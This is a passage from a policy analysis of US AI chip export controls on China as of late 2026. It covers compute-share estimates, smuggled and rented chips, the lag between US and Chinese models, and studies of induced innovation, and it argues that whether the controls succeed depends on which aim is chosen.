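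The Megaspeed affair helped the bills advance, as Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) had predicted. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months.

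At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chips roughly double in performance in that time, so their advantage over anything China could buy under a fixed limit would roughly double too. Congress would widen the lead without deciding how large it should be, and the same argument would resume when the ban expired.

Bessent opposed new legislation even though he wanted tighter controls. Stanciuc reports that he said on November 15, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced." The next day, BIS filed a new rule that Bessent's own department had directed. His point about enforcement is fair in the case of Megaspeed, which Commerce could have blacklisted without a new law. But enforcing the old rules would not have stopped Chinese companies from lawfully renting chips abroad, which is presumably why the Treasury wanted a new rule.

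Since Trump already refuses Blackwell sales, the ban would mainly affect diplomacy. He could no longer offer Xi better chips in exchange for minerals or a longer truce. That is a large part of why supporters want the ban, but it is a real drawback for anyone who thinks good relations with Beijing are worth giving up some of the US lead.

Senators will also be able to ask Lutnick what he was trying to achieve. *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he backed out of a hearing planned for December 10, then agreed to testify in public on December 17. Scott has ordered Lutnick's department to keep all its records on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed.

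## How the chosen aim decides whether the controls have succeeded

By November 2026, four years after the chip controls began, people who agreed on most of the facts still disagreed about whether the controls had worked. China had far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models were only months behind. Chinese defense universities could still get some of Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia had lost most of its Chinese market. Someone who wants the United States to have the largest possible lead will judge these results very differently from someone who wants the world to run on American chips.

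### What would count as failure

US officials seldom said how they would measure success, so most of the entries in this table follow from the reasoning behind each aim.

| Aim | Measure | Failure | Target that officials named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Generations between the best US technology and the best that China can buy or make | Less than two generations | Two generations, never written down as policy |
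| As large a lead as possible | Ratio of US to Chinese compute; months between the best models | A smaller lead than other controls would have produced | None |
| Keeping chips from China's military | Restricted chips, and models trained on them, that the military can use | Military projects that go as well as they would without controls | None |
| Small yard, or de-risking | Ordinary trade lost for each gain in security | Heavy losses in trade that has little to do with security | None |
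| Leadership in AI | Months between the best models | A lead too short to use | None, though Anthropic suggests 12 to 24 months |
| Market share | American share of the chips, cloud services and models in use | Less than about 80 percent in 2030 | 80 percent within five years (David Sacks, July 2025) |

Officials attached a number to only two of these aims, and neither number is firm. Commerce, Defense and State told GAO that the two-generation gap was not a goal. Sacks spoke of 80 percent of "AI" without distinguishing chips from models.

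Success is hardest to judge when the aim is the largest possible lead, because critics and defenders can always disagree about whether a larger one was possible. By contrast, almost any outcome would meet the January 2026 rule's standard that China's computing should "not exceed" America's.

Counting smuggled chips is a poor test of whether the controls have denied a military the chips it needs, because 60 chips would be far too few for a laboratory that needs 10,000 but enough for one that needs only 60.

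### Who has the compute

The research organization Epoch AI estimates where the world's AI compute has ended up since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch can follow them from there in customs records, and it adds an estimate of Chinese production. Citing the same work, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the US took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its share is still growing, and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

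Other estimates of the American advantage are close to this one. The writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses nine to one, and Phillips-Robins and Tan had estimated ten to one in April. The gap can be wider between single sites, which matter for training large models. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

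The result also depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Neither location nor ownership shows who is using a chip. A Chinese company can, for example, rent one in Malaysia that an American company owns.

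### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have three ways around the limit on direct sales, and the estimates for each are rough. Two of the estimates use H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Route | Estimate | Position under US rules before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Illegal |
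| Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips in about a year | BIS says they have needed a license since 2023 |
| Renting | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | Mostly legal |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the total in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. Epoch discounts these cases for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, but thinks the proportion could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each sells, and gives about 700,000.

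The two methods roughly agree, but both depend on limited evidence. About nine-tenths of the alleged computing power comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Epoch's dealer count and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 both draw on an earlier CNAS estimate, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs offices also classify the same goods differently.

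More recent evidence suggests that the total has grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At an assumed 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, including the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Bloomberg also obtained documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). At the usual eight chips a server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model.

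The figure for subsidiaries, cited in Wccftech's *China's Stealth Pipeline for NVIDIA and AMD Chips*, comes from Reuters, which had it from a single industry source. BIS published guidance on these purchases in May 2026 and told Quartz (2026) that it was only clarifying a requirement from 2023. If so, companies had been breaking the rule on a large scale, or at least reading it very differently from the agency.

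Rented compute is the largest unknown. The range in the table, from the May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, is wide because American cloud providers don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The high end is hardly credible, because adding it to the chips Chinese companies own or have smuggled would give them more than half of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Adding the low end instead would give them about an eighth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means, but still introduced the total as an unanswered question.

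This uncertainty is serious for someone who wants the largest lead. A seven-to-one advantage, counted by where the chips are, could be much smaller if counted by who uses them, and Chinese companies expected renting to matter. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them hurrying to rent computing power abroad in early November, before Washington could restrict it.

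### How far behind the models are

Wang estimates that the leading American AI companies are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Researchers can measure such a lag by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. The result varies with the test, and it leaves out any unreleased models on either side.

Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023. By March 2026, the best American model had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The Next Web calls this a lead of less than three percentage points, apparently because 39 is 2.6 percent of 1,503. But Arena ratings have no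 natural zero, and the difference between them is what matters:

chance that users prefer the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 56%

Users would therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a small advantage, but ordinary users may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in weapons research or long programming jobs.

The lag is much shorter than you would expect from the compute figures. Under the earlier formula, if training costs fall fourfold a year and the follower's compute doesn't grow, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of about 17 months. A lead of six to nine months would take only a two- to threefold advantage. Rented and smuggled chips may explain part of the difference. Chinese developers also learn from published methods and from the outputs of American models, and American companies use much of their compute to serve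 far more paying customers. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

So the controls look more successful when judged by compute than by models. Parrack argues that compute will matter more in the future, because a country with nine times as much of it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. On that view, a lead of a few months in models understates the American advantage. The forecast is reasonable, but a country with a good enough model may not need nine times as many copies of it to design a missile.

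### Military access, lost trade and market share

No one has published a comparable estimate for China's military. Purchase records show that defense universities still get small numbers of Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also traced university purchases when it mapped how restricted chips reach China. A better measure would be how much sooner a weapons project finished because of the chips, but outsiders can't observe that.

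Officials also have trouble observing it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten ways of checking on exported chips. They consider it fairly practical to confirm where a chip is, but of the two methods for confirming what a customer does with it, they rate one low in effectiveness and the other medium. Even a visit can mislead inspectors. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working copies of servers with real-looking serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

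If the aim is a small yard, the most relevant figure is how much other business is lost. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the remote-access rule of November 2026. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. Some of that business was what the rule was meant to stop. The rest, such as a Malaysian company's order for local customers, would count against the controls under this aim, but the total doesn't separate the two.

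Chinese retaliation could do more harm. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that American chipmakers buy more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, and that about 90 percent of the rare earths needed for chipmaking come from there. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in semiconductor supply. That favors the US in a long dispute, but it doesn't help an American factory that runs out of a particular material.

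If the aim is market share, the result differs between chips and models. Nvidia's share in China has fallen from about 95 percent to 34 percent or less, though Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American companies also lead by a wide margin in revenue from models.

Downloadable models are a weak point. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as their examples. The chairs said companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, and warned that removing them later would take years.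 Howard Lutnick made a similar argument about dependence for selling chips to China, but in his version China would depend on American technology. The examples show that Chinese models have reached important American companies, but not what share of the market they hold.

### One training run in Malaysia

A hypothetical case shows how far the verdicts can differ. Early in 2026, a Chinese company rents 14,000 B200 chips from a Malaysian data center for 90 days to train a model. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the chips can complete about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, the rental costs about $90 million. The model comes close to the best American ones, and the company lets anyone download it.

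Chinese companies have made smaller deals of this kind. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, and named overseas data centers as a possible source.

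| Aim | Verdict on the Malaysian run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | Failure | The company used current American chips, so its chips were not behind at all |
| As large a lead as possible | Failure | China gained a strong model it could not easily have trained at home |
| Keeping chips from China's military | Success for chips, failure for models | No military user touched the chips, but the army can download the model |
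| Small yard | Success | Ordinary commercial business continued in a third country |
| De-risking | Unclear | The answer depends on whether a strong civilian model counts as a security risk |
| Leadership in AI | Failure | The American lead shrank, leaving less time to use it |
| Market share in chips and cloud | Success | A Chinese customer paid for Nvidia's technology instead of Huawei's |
| Market share in models | Failure | The new model competes with American ones, including in the US |
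| Good relations with Beijing | Success | Washington did nothing that Beijing could object to |

The facts of this case are undisputed, but officials sincerely applying different aims would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Even two supporters of market share could disagree if one cared about Nvidia and the other about American model developers.

Small changes to the case alter some verdicts. If the company keeps its model private, the army can't simply download it. If the Malaysian data center belongs to an American cloud company, the US gains more of the revenue and can end the contract more easily.

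The run would need a license today because its chips total about 42 times the threshold in the remote-access rule. Whether refusing the license would help depends on what the company does next. By total processing performance, the company could replace its B200s with about 42,000 Huawei 910Cs, roughly 7 percent of what Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, those 42,000 would come from other Chinese customers, so China would have less compute overall. Once the shortage ends, Huawei could make more, and the US would have lost a customer and gained little. The company might instead smuggle chips or train a smaller model. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training into China and run the finished models in data centers abroad, where the rule makes running models much easier than training them.

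### Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

Critics argue that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to invent what they can no longer buy. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best causal evidence, though it studies an older rule. The "China Military Catch-All Rule" of June 2007 restricted civilian goods that could make a direct and significant contribution to China's military.

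BIS's draft had covered 77 product categories. After a review of their military use, American exports and availability elsewhere, it dropped 18 and restricted the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They used customs, research and patent records and followed the firms from 2001 to 2013. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is:

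effect = (change at affected firms) − (change at comparison firms)

A boom that raised research equally at all these firms would not affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues also allowed for differences between counties in each year and for firms' earlier growth and patenting.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from the whole world | −55.4% |
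| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Related patent applications by the affected firms' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The effects appeared quickly and grew over time, mainly at firms the state did not own. The result for suppliers matters most for market share, because these firms could replace American sellers. Their percentage increase is very large, but it may reflect a low starting point.

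BIS chose the 59 products mainly for their military use, and Beijing may have been promoting the same technologies for its own reasons. Liu and colleagues checked their results with two other statistical methods, which makes it less likely that Beijing's promotion explains all of the results but can't rule it out. Patents also measure activity better than quality. China has often rewarded companies for filing them, and a firm can file many without matching the product it used to import.

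More basically, greater effort doesn't mean faster progress. A company that loses its best supplier may spend 49 percent more on research and still end up with a worse product than before. The study compares firms with each other, so it doesn't show whether China as a whole advanced faster than it would have without the rule. The most advanced chips are also unusually hard to develop, because making them takes machines that very few firms can build. Even so, the results are good evidence against the claim that controls have no effect on innovation in the target country.

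Jin and colleagues examined the current controls in a 2026 study of China's open AI models. They combined policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and patents with data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers made more "forks", or personal copies, of projects related to language models. The weekly average rose by 0.143 forks per project for China, or about one extra fork per project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for the US. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

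Jin and colleagues describe these results as an association. Other events, such as the release of a popular model, can raise interest in the same weeks. Both governments had supported open-source AI before the controls, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give models away. A fork also takes only one click and may not lead to any further work.

Their findings on use are more informative. Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and researchers at American companies use them too. American patents almost never mention these models, perhaps because company lawyers prefer to leave them out. If so, patents understate how widely American businesses use the models, which would fit what the House chairs found.

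Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of cause, but for an older rule and other goods, while Jin and colleagues cover the right period and technology without isolating the cause. Together, the studies don't settle the argument about AI chips, but they make it likely that the controls redirected Chinese research toward domestic suppliers, efficient methods and open models. That shift is already a serious setback for an official who wants market share, whereas it matters to one who wants the largest lead only if the extra innovation outweighs China's loss of chips.

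### China without the controls

To know what the controls achieved, one would have to compare China's position today with its position if the US had never imposed them:

effect on the lead = (actual lead) − (lead without the controls)

The size of the American lead doesn't show whether the controls helped, because nobody can observe what the lead would have been without them. If Chinese models would otherwise have been level with American ones, a lead of eight months means the controls added eight months. If Chinese models would have been a year behind, because their developers would have had less reason to become efficient, the controls shortened the lead by four months.

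People on both sides of the debate often don't consider what would have happened without the controls. Liu and colleagues quote Gina Raimondo, who said in April 2024 that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that "export controls are working". The gap alone couldn't show that the controls were working, since Chinese chipmakers had been behind for decades. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues instead that the American effort "backfired", pointing to Beijing's order that new state-funded data centers use domestic chips. But Beijing wanted domestic chips long before 2022 and might have issued the order anyway.

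Money is another possible explanation for the American lead. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the US as in China. That figure excludes Chinese state funding, but it suggests that American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls. A sevenfold advantage in compute is therefore not all due to the controls.

Some evidence partly avoids the problem. Epoch found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they could easily get equally good chips at home, so the controls must be making compute scarcer or more expensive. But Beijing's import limits now add to the scarcity, and a higher price doesn't show how much better Chinese models would be without the controls.

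Proposed rule changes offer another partial comparison with a world without American controls. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Together, these would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. The estimate supports the view that the earlier ban was keeping a lot of computing power out of China. But Beijing then let in only a small number of H200s. It had less reason to limit imports in 2022, but if it had done so without American controls, China would have gained less than the permitted sales suggest.

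The controls have probably reduced China's compute by a lot and slowed the development of its models by less. Evidence on prices and quantities supports the first claim fairly well. The second rests more on judgment, because the studies of innovation suggest the opposite effect but can't measure its size.

### Five years or fifteen

A control can also succeed for a while and fail later. Suppose that it cuts China's computing power at once to a fraction s of what it would have been, but that the extra effort it provokes makes China's supply grow h times as fast each year. After t years, China's compute as a share of what it would otherwise have been is:

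s × h<sup>t</sup>

In an invented example, a control cuts China's compute to a third but raises its yearly growth factor by 10 percent. China then has 54 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had after 5 years, and 139 percent after 15. It catches up with the level it would have reached without the control after about 11 and a half years. If the growth factor rises by 20 percent instead, this takes 6 years, and if it rises by 5 percent, more than 22. A critic and a defender of the control can therefore both be right if they have different periods in mind.

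The evidence favors the defenders of the controls for the next few years, but four years of experience is little basis for predicting year 15. Epoch expects Huawei's production to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, so China's chip supply does not seem close to catching up. Chinese factories may solve the memory problem later, and the 2007 study, in which the response grew over time, suggests that early results can be misleading.

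How much the later years matter depends on the aim. If AI helps to build better AI, a country that leads from 2026 to 2030 might keep its lead for good, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2037 would come too late. But 2037 matters to someone worried about market share, because Huawei could by then be selling to the whole world. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that selling H200s helps Chinese developers in the short term without keeping them on American chips in the long term, which would be a poor result over either period.

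### Can the policy fail?

Officials can defend the controls against almost any result because the controls have so many aims. If Chinese models catch up, officials can say that the purpose was to keep chips from the military. If the military gets chips, they can point out that China still has less computing power than the US. If Nvidia loses its customers, they can say that protecting sales was never an aim. Smuggling can be cited as evidence of failure, because chips are getting past the controls, or of success, because Chinese companies badly want the chips they are being denied. A policy is hard to improve when no evidence can count against it, because nobody can tell which parts to change.

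Critics can also call a wide gap proof that the controls needlessly hurt trade, and a narrow gap proof that the controls don't work.

Defenders reasonably reply that aims should change when the technology does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first chip rule. An agency that still thought of AI chips mainly as parts for supercomputers and missiles would have missed the most important development in the field. BIS was responding to that development when it put more weight on advanced models in 2023.

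That reply explains some of the changes much better than others. The shift toward market share in 2025 came with a new president, and was not made necessary by any discovery about chips. The concern for good relations with Beijing followed a change in bargaining power, when China used its rare earths as leverage. Governments may reasonably respond to such events too, but they are then giving up one goal for another, and the older goal may have gone unmet in the meantime.

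A change of aim is easier to defend if officials announce it before the results are in and report how the old aim turned out. Officials did neither when they approved almost 880,000 chips for China while still speaking of technological superiority. They could have said how much of the lead they expected to lose and what they expected to gain in return. Sacks's 80 percent is crude, but anyone can check it in 2030. An official who wants a lead could make a forecast that is as easy to check, such as a compute ratio of at least five to one and a lag of at least a year by the end of 2028.
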